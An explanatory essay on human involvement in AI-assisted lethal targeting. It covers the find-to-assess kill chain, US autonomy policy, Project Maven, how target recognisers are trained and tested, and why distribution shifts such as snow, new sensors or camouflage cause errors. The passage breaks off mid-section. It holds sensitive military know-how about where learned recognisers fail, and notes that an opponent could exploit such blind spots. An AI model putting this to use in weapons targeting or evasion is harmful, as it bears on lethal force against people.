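# Human-in-the-loop control of lethal targeting: why learned systems struggle when conditions change, and why people still train them

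## Where people and learned software sit in targeting

Human-in-the-loop control of lethal targeting means keeping people involved when armed forces use software to choose what to attack. Militaries now search drone video and satellite pictures for possible targets using machine learning, which is software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A common argument is that learned systems need many examples and a problem that doesn't change, and that armed forces have neither in battle because the enemy hides, changes equipment and moves to new ground. On this view, people must keep teaching the systems for as long as anyone uses them.

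This argument's conclusion is about teaching, though people often take it as a case for having a human approve each strike. Teaching happens in a different place from that approval, and mostly at a different time. Following one attack from start to finish shows where teaching happens.

### One sighting, six steps

Military planners commonly divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, select, engage, and assess. In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone films a village road at dusk, and something the size of a truck is under a row of trees.

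The first step in targeting is to find possible targets. A person decides which road a drone should watch. A target recogniser, a model that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, then goes through the video frame by frame. It draws a box round each possible target and attaches a class and a score, such as "rocket launcher, 0.74". An analyst looks at the box and either keeps it or rejects it, for example if the object looks like a timber lorry. Unless somebody is also watching the raw video, the analyst sees only what the recogniser flagged, so a launcher that the software missed might never be seen by a person.

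Fixing the vehicle means locating it precisely enough to act on and becoming more certain of what it is. Software matches the picture to a map and works out coordinates. It may also retrieve a radar image or an intercepted radio signal from the same spot. The analyst has to judge whether these relate to the same object, since a signal from the village could come from a launcher's crew or from a house thirty metres away.

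When the vehicle drives off, tracking software links the box in one frame to the box in the next and predicts where the vehicle should reappear after it passes behind a barn. If two trucks come out, the software may move the label "launcher" to the wrong one, and someone has to notice the mistake.

Selecting means choosing this vehicle, out of everything in view, as the target and choosing the weapon to attack it with. Software can rank the vehicle against other candidates, check it against a list of protected sites and propose a weapon. The US military uses the Maven Smart System for this work. It puts yellow boxes round potential targets and blue ones round friendly forces and no-strike zones, and one of its tools recommends which bombers and munitions to assign. The commander still has to decide whether the vehicle is a military objective and whether the expected gain justifies the expected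 harm to people living along the road.

To engage, a person gives the order and a crew releases the weapon. Software may steer it, and some weapons carry their own recogniser to keep the target in view if jamming cuts the radio link. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hitting a target with one small drone in the war in Ukraine currently takes three to six people in a typical strike. They include a pilot for each drone in the group, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

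Assessment is the last step. Software compares pictures from before and after the attack and marks what changed. An analyst decides whether the vehicle is out of action and, if the pictures are good enough, what it was. If it turns out to have been a timber lorry, somebody has to tell the people who maintain the recogniser before that finding can help with the next attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

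A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to people but does not itself attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Both can use the same recogniser; they differ in whether its output goes to a person or directly triggers an attack.

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks a target only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The main difference is that an attack with a human on the loop goes ahead if the operator does nothing, whether because they are looking elsewhere or because they take twelve seconds to decide when only ten are available. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack while it happens, although somebody launched the weapon and presumably chose the area it would search.

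American policy calls a weapon with a human in the loop "semi-autonomous", meaning it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This includes many "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on the chosen target by themselves, so the human in the loop does not have to control the weapon after launch.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the CSIS paper illustrates the problem. CSIS reports in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true if "end-to-end" sets a higher bar than "fully autonomous". CSIS uses "end-to-end" for a machine that takes a goal,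 plans its own route, navigates without satellite positioning, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike. A drone could lack half of these abilities and still be an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because the definition covers only selecting and engaging targets.

### The American rule

The best-known official rule on people's role in targeting is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. Its general requirement is that developers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

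The "appropriate" level of human judgment is not fixed. A 2018 US government paper explained that it can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Judgment also does not require manual control. A commander who understands how a weapon behaves and decides where, when and why to release it may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves the individual target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

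The directive sets other conditions, but they do not amount to a ban. According to the Department of Defense's announcement of the 2023 text, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a weapon must have performed properly under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve any weapon covered by the review process before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. In early 2026 a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, set a stricter limit by rejecting contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented coercive actions.

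The directive also leaves a gap for software. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or to any system that is not a weapon system, so the software that boxed the truck, ranked it and suggested a bomb appears to fall outside it as long as a person gives the order. CSIS wants the Pentagon to close this gap, but it describes its proposal in two inconsistent ways. Its definition would add software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which still excludes a program that can only recommend. CSIS also says the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which seems to include such a program.

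In a letter to the defense secretary on 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego instead separated autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and the recommendations of decision-support systems, and asked how the department would prevent friendly fire from any of them (Gallego, 2026). That approach seems more useful here because a detection error on a screen needs a different remedy from one inside a missile, though either can kill the driver of the timber lorry.

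It is uncertain whether the 2023 text still applies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the secretary 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. A limited search up to early December 2026 found no update and no report of one, but this does not prove that the 2023 text is still in force. By law, the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of a change within 30 days, but that notice need not be made public.

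### Approving a strike and teaching the software

Project Maven began on 26 April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, worried about China's progress in military AI, set up an "Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team" by memo. The team started with $70 million and a fairly narrow job, to have software go through imagery and drone video that analysts would otherwise have had to watch. By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand for the project. Its leaders, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor and Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, presented it as decision support with a human in the loop, not as an autonomous weapon. Cukor said people and computers would "work symbiotically to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Google was an early contractor but did not renew its contract after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took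 over the work. The team bought software under an unusual kind of contract that treated it as permanently in development, so that suppliers could keep changing it.

Classifying an image is a different job from approving a strike. Most modern image recognisers classify with a neural network, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A picture goes in as a list of pixel values. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation to the sums (such as replacing every negative number with zero) and repeats this layer after layer. It then outputs one number for each class. Each training example has a label, which is the correct answer, such as "launcher" or "civilian truck", and is usually attached by a person. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the labels.

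Suppose that a half-trained network looks at a picture labelled "launcher" and gives that class a probability of 0.20. A common measure of the error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled answer:

loss = −ln(0.20) ≈ 1.61

For each weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

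new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

After one such step over all the weights, the probability might be 0.25 and the loss 1.39. The program repeats this over the whole collection of pictures many times. Nobody gives the network a definition of a launcher. It has only the pictures and the answers, so if a picture of a timber lorry is wrongly labelled "launcher", the same arithmetic moves the weights in the wrong direction. Engineers normally freeze the weights once training ends, so a recogniser in use does not learn from its mistakes until somebody trains it again.

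"Human in the loop" covers two jobs. In the approval loop, a person accepts, rejects or stops an attack. In the training loop, people select and label data, correct the model and retrain it. Approval takes seconds or minutes and decides what happens to one truck, while training usually takes far longer and determines how the model treats every truck after that. If the model draws a target box round a timber lorry and the operator rejects it, the driver is saved, but the model's weights don't change. Given a similar picture, the model will draw the same box again unless someone has recorded the rejection, checked it and trained the model on it.

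The rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment" concerns the use of force, so it applies mainly to the approval loop and the commander's decisions around it. American policy also gives some attention to the other job. The White House memorandum counts "data pipelines and labeling systems" as one layer of what it calls the AI technology stack, alongside chips and data centers.

Either loop can exist without the other. For example, when a pilot flies a drone into a target by hand, with no learned software aboard, the pilot is part of an approval loop but there is no training loop.

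The opposite case is a munition that a crew launches over a stretch of front to attack air-defence radars. It has no radio link, so nobody can approve the target or call the weapon back. The human is out of the loop in the usual sense, but people chose and labelled the pictures that determine what the munition treats as a radar vehicle. If the enemy begins to mount its radars on ordinary lorries, somebody has to notice that the munitions are missing their targets, obtain and label pictures of the new vehicles, retrain and test the model, and load it onto the munitions still in store. If anything, this weapon depends on its trainers more than a supervised one does, because no operator can catch the model's mistakes.

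The argument about data and change, if its premises are true, supports only having people in the training loop. An army could therefore accept the whole argument, hire a large staff of labellers, and still send out weapons that nobody supervises. Justifying a person who approves each strike requires the further premise that this person would notice the model's error in time to act, using evidence that the model lacked or misread. That may well be true in some settings, but facts about neural networks can't establish it because it is a claim about people under pressure.

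## What a learned target recogniser needs from its data

The case for keeping people in the training loop starts from the claim that a learned recogniser works only if its training examples are plentiful and resemble what it will encounter in use. We can better judge this claim by following one image through training and then asking what we can conclude from the error count at the end.

### One image through training

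Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, the main benchmark for recognising vehicles in SAR images has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on 3,671 MSTAR images and tested it on 3,203 others.

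Each image was 128 pixels square, so the T-72 enters the network as 16,384 brightness values. Ten raw scores come out, one for each type of vehicle. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

probability of class k = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Early in training, the recogniser might give each of the ten vehicle classes a probability of about 0.10. The label is "T-72", so the loss is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. The slope of this loss with respect to the T-72 score is the probability minus one, or about −0.90. For each of the other nine scores, the slope is the probability itself, about +0.10. Training moves against the slope, so this picture pushes the T-72 score up and the other nine down. Carrying the calculation back through the layers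 gives the adjustment for every weight.

If the tank stood on the same patch of grass in every picture, weights that respond to the grass would lower the loss just as weights that respond to the turret do.

Shaya's program ran through the training images thirty times, and the trained network then identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1% of 3,203 test images. This result doesn't tell a commander the error rate on images that haven't been taken yet, which is what he or she needs to know.

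### From counted errors to future ones

Learning theory has a name for each of these quantities. The empirical risk is the average loss over the examples in hand. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, write it as:

R̂(h) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h is the model, xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ is its label, ℓ is the loss and n is the number of examples. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of errors. The true risk is the average loss over everything the model could meet, with each case weighted by how often it occurs:

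R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

E is the expected value over the distribution of images and labels. This distribution describes how often launchers appear compared with lorries, how often either appears in snow, and which side of them the sensor captures.

Nobody can calculate the true risk, because that would take every possible picture. Training lowers the empirical risk instead, and a theorem connects the two. If training chooses among |H| possible models, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

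true error − empirical error ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

More examples narrow the gap. More candidate models widen it, because one of a huge number of candidates may fit the examples by luck.

For large networks, this bound is useless even under ideal conditions. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) gives 60 million weights and roughly a million training images for the breakthrough network that revived the field in 2012. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the formula allows a gap of about 26, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

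Engineers get a usable bound by testing the model on images kept out of training. Because the model is fixed before the test begins, there is only one candidate and ln|H| is zero. With 3,203 independent test images, the gap between the measured and true error rates is at most 2.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Both uses of the theorem require the sample to come from the population the result is applied to. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the average of the population it came from. Kouw and Loog point out that it doesn't limit the distance to another population's average. The standard results of learning theory all assume that training and test data come from one distribution, according to *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013). So if an army tests its recogniser on summer pictures from its own training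 range, the theorem gives a bound for summer on that range but none for a winter front in another country, however many summer pictures the army adds.

### A forced choice among known vehicles

Softmax adds a further assumption, called the closed-set assumption, that every input belongs to one of the classes the model was trained on. Its outputs always add up to one across those classes, so all the probability goes to vehicles that the trainers thought of.

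Suppose a recogniser has three classes, launcher, tank and timber lorry, and a drone films a combine harvester. The raw scores are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the operator's screen shows "launcher, 0.94". Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 would have produced the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Low scores for all three classes might have been a hint that the harvester resembled nothing in the training data, but the conversion discards it. At best, the 0.94 means that the object is probably a launcher if it belongs to one of the three classes.

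Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network can become almost certain of its answer on very strange inputs, rather than giving each answer a similar probability. These networks replace negative sums with zero, which makes their scores straight-line functions of the pixel values within each of a finite number of regions. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there, and the differences between its scores then keep growing. For example, if scores of 4, 1 and 0 become roughly 8, 2 and 0, the top probability rises from 0.936 to 0.997. It approaches 1 as the multiplier increases.

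The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a maximum. The overconfidence is also avoidable. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built classifiers with provably low confidence far from the training data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that adding one extra class can stop confidence from rising arbitrarily high there. These methods work, but mainly for inputs that are mathematically far from the training data. A combine harvester in a field is a large metal vehicle with wheels, and its pixels may be quite close to those of a launcher.

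Many detectors can output "none of these", either because they have a "background" class or because they score each class separately. This helps, but the model still has to learn from examples what counts as background.

Shaya's radar experiments tested a similar case with forty types of civilian vehicle. For thirty types, the network had training images at the downward viewing angle used in the test. For the other ten, it had images only at an angle 45 degrees away. It labelled 89.5% of the test images of those ten as one of the thirty, compared with 75% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on the ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at the test angle. Adding test-angle images for most of the vehicles therefore made recognition of the rest worse. An object that belongs to none of the network's classes would presumably fare no better, since every available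 label would be wrong.

A high score is therefore poor evidence that an object is familiar. Shaya suggests relying instead on the viewing angle, which a radar's operators always know. If the library has no images of a candidate vehicle near that angle, the system should pass the picture to an analyst, whatever the score.

### How many tests a 1% claim needs

A recogniser that has made no mistakes in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

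(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A model that gets all 30 test images right could still have an error rate as high as about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 images with no mistakes, or about 475 with one mistake.

Now let the recogniser cover five types of vehicle, in four seasons, through three sensors (a daylight camera, a thermal camera and radar), at three ranges. Range is a real concern in this field: *YOLOatr* describes studies that trained on thermal images taken at shorter distances and tested on longer ones (*YOLOatr* (2025) calls such data sets "decorrelated"). The conditions multiply:

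5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations

180 × 300 = 54,000 labelled test images

The 54,000 test images cannot also be used for training. This one test would have used more than a third of Project Maven's 150,000 labelled images. The list also leaves out camouflage nets, damage, night, smoke and viewing angle. Adding only camouflage, either on or off, would double the total.

The images also have to be independent of one another. Shaya chose not to split radar images randomly between training and testing, because images of the same vehicle from similar angles are nearly identical. For the same reason, three hundred frames from one pass over one launcher provide closer to one independent test than three hundred.

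If the 300 test images are a random draw from the conditions of actual use, they are enough to bound the average error at 1%, however many combinations exist. But a low average can hide complete failure in one combination. With 180 equally common combinations, a recogniser could fail on every picture in one of them, say radar launchers at long range in winter, and its average error would rise by only 0.56 percentage points. An opponent who discovered this would move the launchers at long range in winter. The draw would then no longer match the conditions of use, and the 1% bound would no longer apply. The 54,000 images are needed to bound the error in each combination without knowing which ones the enemy will choose.

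Engineers could run fewer tests by assuming that some neighbouring combinations of conditions behave alike, such as those that differ only in whether it is spring or autumn. This is often sensible, but they haven't tested that assumption.

Even a proven error rate of 1% may be too high for a system that makes many decisions. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes an inspection system that was right on 95% of image patches but had to examine up to thirty patches per item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a thirty-patch item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. With a 1% error rate, it is still 26%. Errors on neighbouring patches tend to occur together, so the real figures would probably be lower, but a recogniser processing drone video makes decisions on far more than thirty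 frames.

### Why labelled military images are scarce

Armed forces have plenty of raw footage but lack labelled images of the objects that matter most, which are rare. If one vehicle in 10,000 on a road network is a launcher, collecting 300 independent sightings means going through about three million vehicles, and someone must be able to confirm which ones were launchers.

Secrecy makes training data harder to get. The owner of a new launcher keeps it indoors, and analysts elsewhere may know it only from street-level footage of a parade in good weather. Those who do get overhead images tend to classify them. For radar, *SAIPAS* (2025) attributes the shortage of large labelled data sets to the cost of collecting images and the confidentiality of operational ones. Labelling also takes skill. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that speckle,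 geometric distortion and complicated scattering make radar images hard to interpret by eye, and they list better large data sets among their three priorities for the field.

MSTAR, a public dataset from the late 1990s, has ten vehicles. ATRNet-STAR, the much larger public dataset that Shaya used for the forty-vehicle experiments, contains cars, vans, buses, trucks and a few special vehicles, all civilian. Research groups can hire a bus for testing, but they can't get another army's air-defence radar that way. Classified collections are surely larger than the public ones, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

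Good training data is harder to get in battle. In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, Kott (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, expected battlefield systems to have to learn from very few samples, almost none of them usefully labelled. He also expected the enemy to plant some samples as deliberate deceptions, a problem with no real equivalent in most civilian work.

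### The argument as its proponents make it

In 2018, the cognitive scientist Marcus argued that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, excels at closed-end classification, where a wide range of signals maps onto a limited number of categories. It needs plenty of data and a test set that closely resembles the training set. It works less well when it lacks either, or when the space of cases is "broad and filled with novelty". Marcus also thought it suited stable worlds such as the board game Go, and gave Google Flu Trends as a warning. That system predicted flu activity from web searches and did well at first, but missed the peak of the 2013 season.

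This reflects the distinction between interpolation, which fills in between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to copy even numbers, written in binary, from input to output. The networks correctly copied the training numbers and some new even numbers, but failed on every odd number, for example returning 14 for 15. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 there.

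Marcus acknowledges that those networks were tiny by present standards. Stadelmann and colleagues show a similar problem with gaps inside the known range, using a curve fitted to eleven noisy points from a parabola. The curve fits well where the points are close together, but it drifts away from the parabola in a wide gap between the eighth and ninth points, where there were no examples to constrain it. It still produces a value at every position in the gap. A more flexible model, such as a deep network, could swing wildly between the same two points.

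Stadelmann and colleagues also give a hypothetical military case. A system ranks a site as a likely target because its features match those of hostile sites from earlier conflicts, but a civilian delivery business has since begun to produce the same pattern. The system matches the pattern correctly, but its recommendation is wrong because the pattern no longer reliably indicates a hostile site. Training on more examples from the earlier conflicts would only raise the site's score.

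Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, made the most direct application to war in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She described a vision model that mislabelled a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine after a simulator had turned them into unusual positions. Such positions, though rare on a road, are common on a battlefield. Cummings concluded that systems relying on computer vision in dynamic settings were likely to be "extremely unreliable", especially in situations they had never met, and that such situations are the nature of warfare. Engineers also did not know how to predict when these misidentifications would happen.

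Cummings made an exception for fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges and buildings. The Tomahawk cruise missile finds these more accurately than a pilot can by comparing the scene with a stored map, without machine learning. The argument therefore concerns targets whose appearance or surroundings can change between the last training image and the attack.

Hughes, a legal scholar, applied Marcus's list of limits to the law of armed conflict. Hughes concluded that deep learning could comply with targeting rules in some very narrow circumstances, but that fully autonomous weapons should not use it to recognise targets unless developers could make it explainable and able to take context into account.

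### No guarantee is less than no use

The weak form of the data argument is that nobody has a guarantee of how well a recogniser will perform outside the distribution of its training and test data. A stronger form is that the recogniser will not perform usefully there at all.

The weak claim follows from the mathematics above, at least for the standard guarantee, but the strong claim does not, because without a guarantee the error rate is unknown and may be low. The simple training bound put no limit on the 2012 network's error rate, yet the network went on to start an industry. Even Marcus's copying networks, which look like the clearest example of failure outside the training data, got three of four binary digits right when they turned 15 (1111) into 14 (1110).

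The proponents mostly assert something closer to the weak form. Marcus writes that performance gets worse. Stadelmann and colleagues grant that a well-trained model probably works very well on average and for typical inputs. Cummings comes closest to the strong claim, but limits it to the technology of 2019 and calls it "far too premature" to say that machines would never cope with battlefield uncertainty. Readers go beyond these works if they take them as proof that learned recognisers can't function in war.

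A learned recogniser can keep some of its ability when the scenes change. When Shaya tested a network on scenes absent from its training data, it still chose the correct one of forty vehicle types 22.8% of the time, where guessing would have given 2.5%. That accuracy is too low to justify firing a missile, and the network would be dangerous in a munition with no radio link, but it may save time for an analyst who has to rank a thousand pictures by interest.

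Theory can also say something about new conditions, if they are related to the old ones. One bound that Kouw and Loog report compares a model trained in the old conditions with the best possible model for the new ones:

extra error in the new conditions ≤ joint error + ½ × divergence + complexity term

The joint error is the lowest combined error that any single model could achieve across both sets of conditions. The divergence measures how much the rate at which two models disagree can change between the two sets of pictures. The last term depends on how flexible the models are. If a launcher looks much the same in both places and one model could handle both, the first two terms are small and the old model should transfer fairly well. The joint error is large when, for example, the same outline means "launcher" in one country and "timber lorry" in the next. In that case, according to *A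 survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), no classifier does well on both and training only on the old data is hopeless.

This qualifies the weak claim but doesn't refute it. Finding the joint error requires labelled pictures from the new conditions, and those are scarce. Pretraining on large general collections can reduce the number of labelled examples needed for training, but it doesn't change the 3/n rule for testing.

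The weak claim is enough to support a continuing role for people, although a slightly different one from the role its proponents usually stress. It shows first that somebody has to check the recogniser against labelled pictures from the new place. The model may need no further training for now if it makes no errors on 300 independent pictures, but it does need more if it makes forty.

### Whether anyone can sample a war

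A more radical argument would close the gap between the two claims by showing that no sample of human affairs can be adequate. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, as part of a case against artificial general intelligence. They argue that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, and that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. In a non-ergodic process the two differ, or the long-run average doesn't settle at all. They infer that the data a model receives in use will always come from a different distribution than its training data, so a small empirical risk guarantees nothing about its future performance.

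The inference fails because a process can be non-ergodic in one quantity and still easy to sample in another, as their own example shows. In a repeated gamble, each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. A typical player loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Wealth is therefore non-ergodic. But the odds are the same in every round, so anyone who recorded a few hundred rounds could estimate them well and use them in the next hundred.

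Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple gamble does not carry over to real complex systems. That may be so, but the argument then depends on a further premise, that the quantity a model relies on keeps changing. For a target recogniser, this is true of some quantities and not others. The length of a launcher's chassis can be sampled and will stay the same until somebody builds a new launcher, whereas a general's plan for next week may be impossible to sample. The decisions crews make every day, such as where to park and what to throw over the vehicle, fall between these two.

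Even if the distributions always differ, only the weak conclusion follows, that low training error "provides no guarantee as to future performance", in Landgrebe and Smith's words. Their formula treats distributions as either the same or different. Conditions in July differ from those in June, so a recogniser tested in June has no strict guarantee in July, but few people would expect it to fail abruptly when the month changes. The effect on performance depends on how large the difference is and whether it affects the features that the model uses.

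They also concede that partial models of complex systems can work. Their examples include language models, which they call very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. Their impossibility claim is about modelling the total behaviour of a human mind, which a program that draws boxes round trucks does not need to do. The program does need the trucks it encounters in the coming weeks to look enough like those in its training data, and an enemy who wants to survive has a strong reason to make them look different.

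## How changing battlefield conditions cause errors

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Enemy camouflage can cause one, as can a change in the weather, a new camera, or a battle that moves into a town full of civilian traffic. These changes cause errors in different ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

For a picture x and its correct label y, probability theory gives two ways to write how often the pair turns up:

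p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

p(x) is how common a picture is, and p(y) is how common a class of vehicle is. The bar means "given", so p(y | x) is the chance that something with this appearance belongs to class y, and p(x | y) describes how vehicles of class y tend to look. War can change any of the four, and it can bring in classes missing from the training data.

### Snow, smoke and new sensors

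After the first snowfall, white scenes become common and brown ones rare, but a launcher in a white scene is still a launcher:

p_use(x) ≠ p_train(x), but p_use(y | x) = p_train(y | x)

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of pictures a model sees changes but the correct answer for each picture does not. It can cause errors because real models are accurate mainly on pictures similar to their training examples, and they may rely on cues specific to the old scenes, such as a dark hull against pale sand. A model that gave the right answer for every possible picture would be unaffected.

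The error in use is an average over the training conditions in which each picture has a new weight:

error in use = average of w(x) × error on x, where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Suppose snow scenes make up 1% of the training data and half of what a drone films in January. Each snow scene then has a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50. If the recogniser gets 30% of snow scenes wrong, they add 0.3 percentage points to its average error on the training data and 15 points in January. Engineers can apply the same weights during training so that the few snow scenes count for more. If the training data contains no snow scenes, the weight can't be calculated because it would mean dividing by zero, so someone has to collect snow images.

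Falling snow, rain and smoke also hide parts of the vehicle, which makes the task harder for any observer. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured how much this affects CLIP models in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. CLIP is a family of models trained on pictures and captions from the internet. It can classify a vehicle by comparing the picture with written class names, so it can start without labelled military pictures. The team collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 military vehicle types and covered a growing share of each picture with grey bars, a sliding grey block, or small grey marks that imitated rain and snow.

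One version of CLIP identified 81.0% of the clean pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when bars covered about 80% of the picture, and by 60.2 points when rain covered the same share. The number of missing pixels therefore can't explain the gap. The rain's thin streaks break up every edge and texture in the picture, while bars leave some parts of the vehicle whole.

Accuracy on clean pictures was also a poor guide to accuracy in bad weather. Two smaller versions tied at 34.8% on clean pictures, but their accuracy averaged about 13% and 21% across all levels of simulated snow. The one that did better in snow was a transformer, a type of network that compares distant parts of a picture from its first layers.

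Van Woerden and colleagues also report that training on military pictures made CLIP less robust, but their main measure of robustness divides accuracy under snow by accuracy on clean pictures, which penalises any model that starts from a higher score. On clean pictures, one version of CLIP scored 55.6% without this training and 84.0% after the team trained only its final layer (the paper's abstract gives 88.0%). With simulated snow over 30% of the picture, the trained model fell to 43.1% and the original to 49.1%. Averaged across all snow levels, however, both had an accuracy of about 30% when the division is undone. When the team trained every layer, the model averaged about 42% in snow and scored 93.3% on clean pictures. Training the whole model therefore helped in snow too, though much less than it helped on clean pictures.

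Grey dots only crudely imitate winter conditions. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used 289 vehicle images cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine to test the version of CLIP that had scored 81.0%. It got 81% right in the first video, which was the snowy one, 45% in the second, which had poor picture quality, and 88% in the third. Picture quality seems to have mattered more than snow on the ground.

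A side experiment on dog breeds, using a different model, supports the same conclusion. The model was right on 94% of a group of photographs of dogs in real snow, compared with 90% overall. When the team degraded the test pictures with artificial snow, rain, blur and black areas, its accuracy dropped to 38%. Anyone claiming that a recogniser "works in snow" therefore needs to specify whether the snow is behind the vehicle, on top of it, or in the air in front of the lens.

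The Ukrainian result is encouraging for a model with no military training, but the test was fairly easy in some respects. People had already found the vehicles and cut them out of the frames, and the model only had to name each one's broad function, such as self-propelled artillery. The videos may have been in CLIP's training data. Frames from the same video also share lighting, camera and road, so the 289 images are far from independent.

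A change of sensor can reduce accuracy more than a change of weather. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports the best-known case, a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. An experimental recogniser had worked well on data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent".

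In Simpson's account, the 90% was the model's own confidence in its answers, though people often retell the story as one about users who believed the model was 90% accurate. The difference matters because disappointed users can run another test, but an operator who sees a score of 0.90 on the screen has no sign that anything is wrong. Simpson blamed the training data and did not want the Air Force to give up on target recognition. The report doesn't include the number of test images, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from this test which of them caused the drop.

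The standard radar benchmark, MSTAR, hid this problem for years because its training and test images are much alike. Shaya's accuracy on MSTAR was 99.1%, whereas accuracy in unfamiliar scenes on the newer ATRNet-STAR was 22.8%. The gap can't be read as one model's drop in accuracy, because ATRNet-STAR is also a harder test, with forty target types instead of ten. Still, a score near 99% on MSTAR is little evidence of how well a radar system will identify targets over new ground.

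Camera studies still produce such scores. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes a 2026 study in which a network scored 98.83% on five classes of military vehicles and aircraft. The researchers split one collection of 7,747 images into training and test sets. A decision tree, a much simpler method that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs, scored 90.12% in the same study. Such a simple method should struggle with varied photographs, so its high score suggests that many test images closely resembled training images.

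### The same recogniser on an emptier road

Changing how often targets appear can ruin a recogniser's output even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in training:

p_use(y) ≠ p_train(y), but p_use(x | y) = p_train(x | y)

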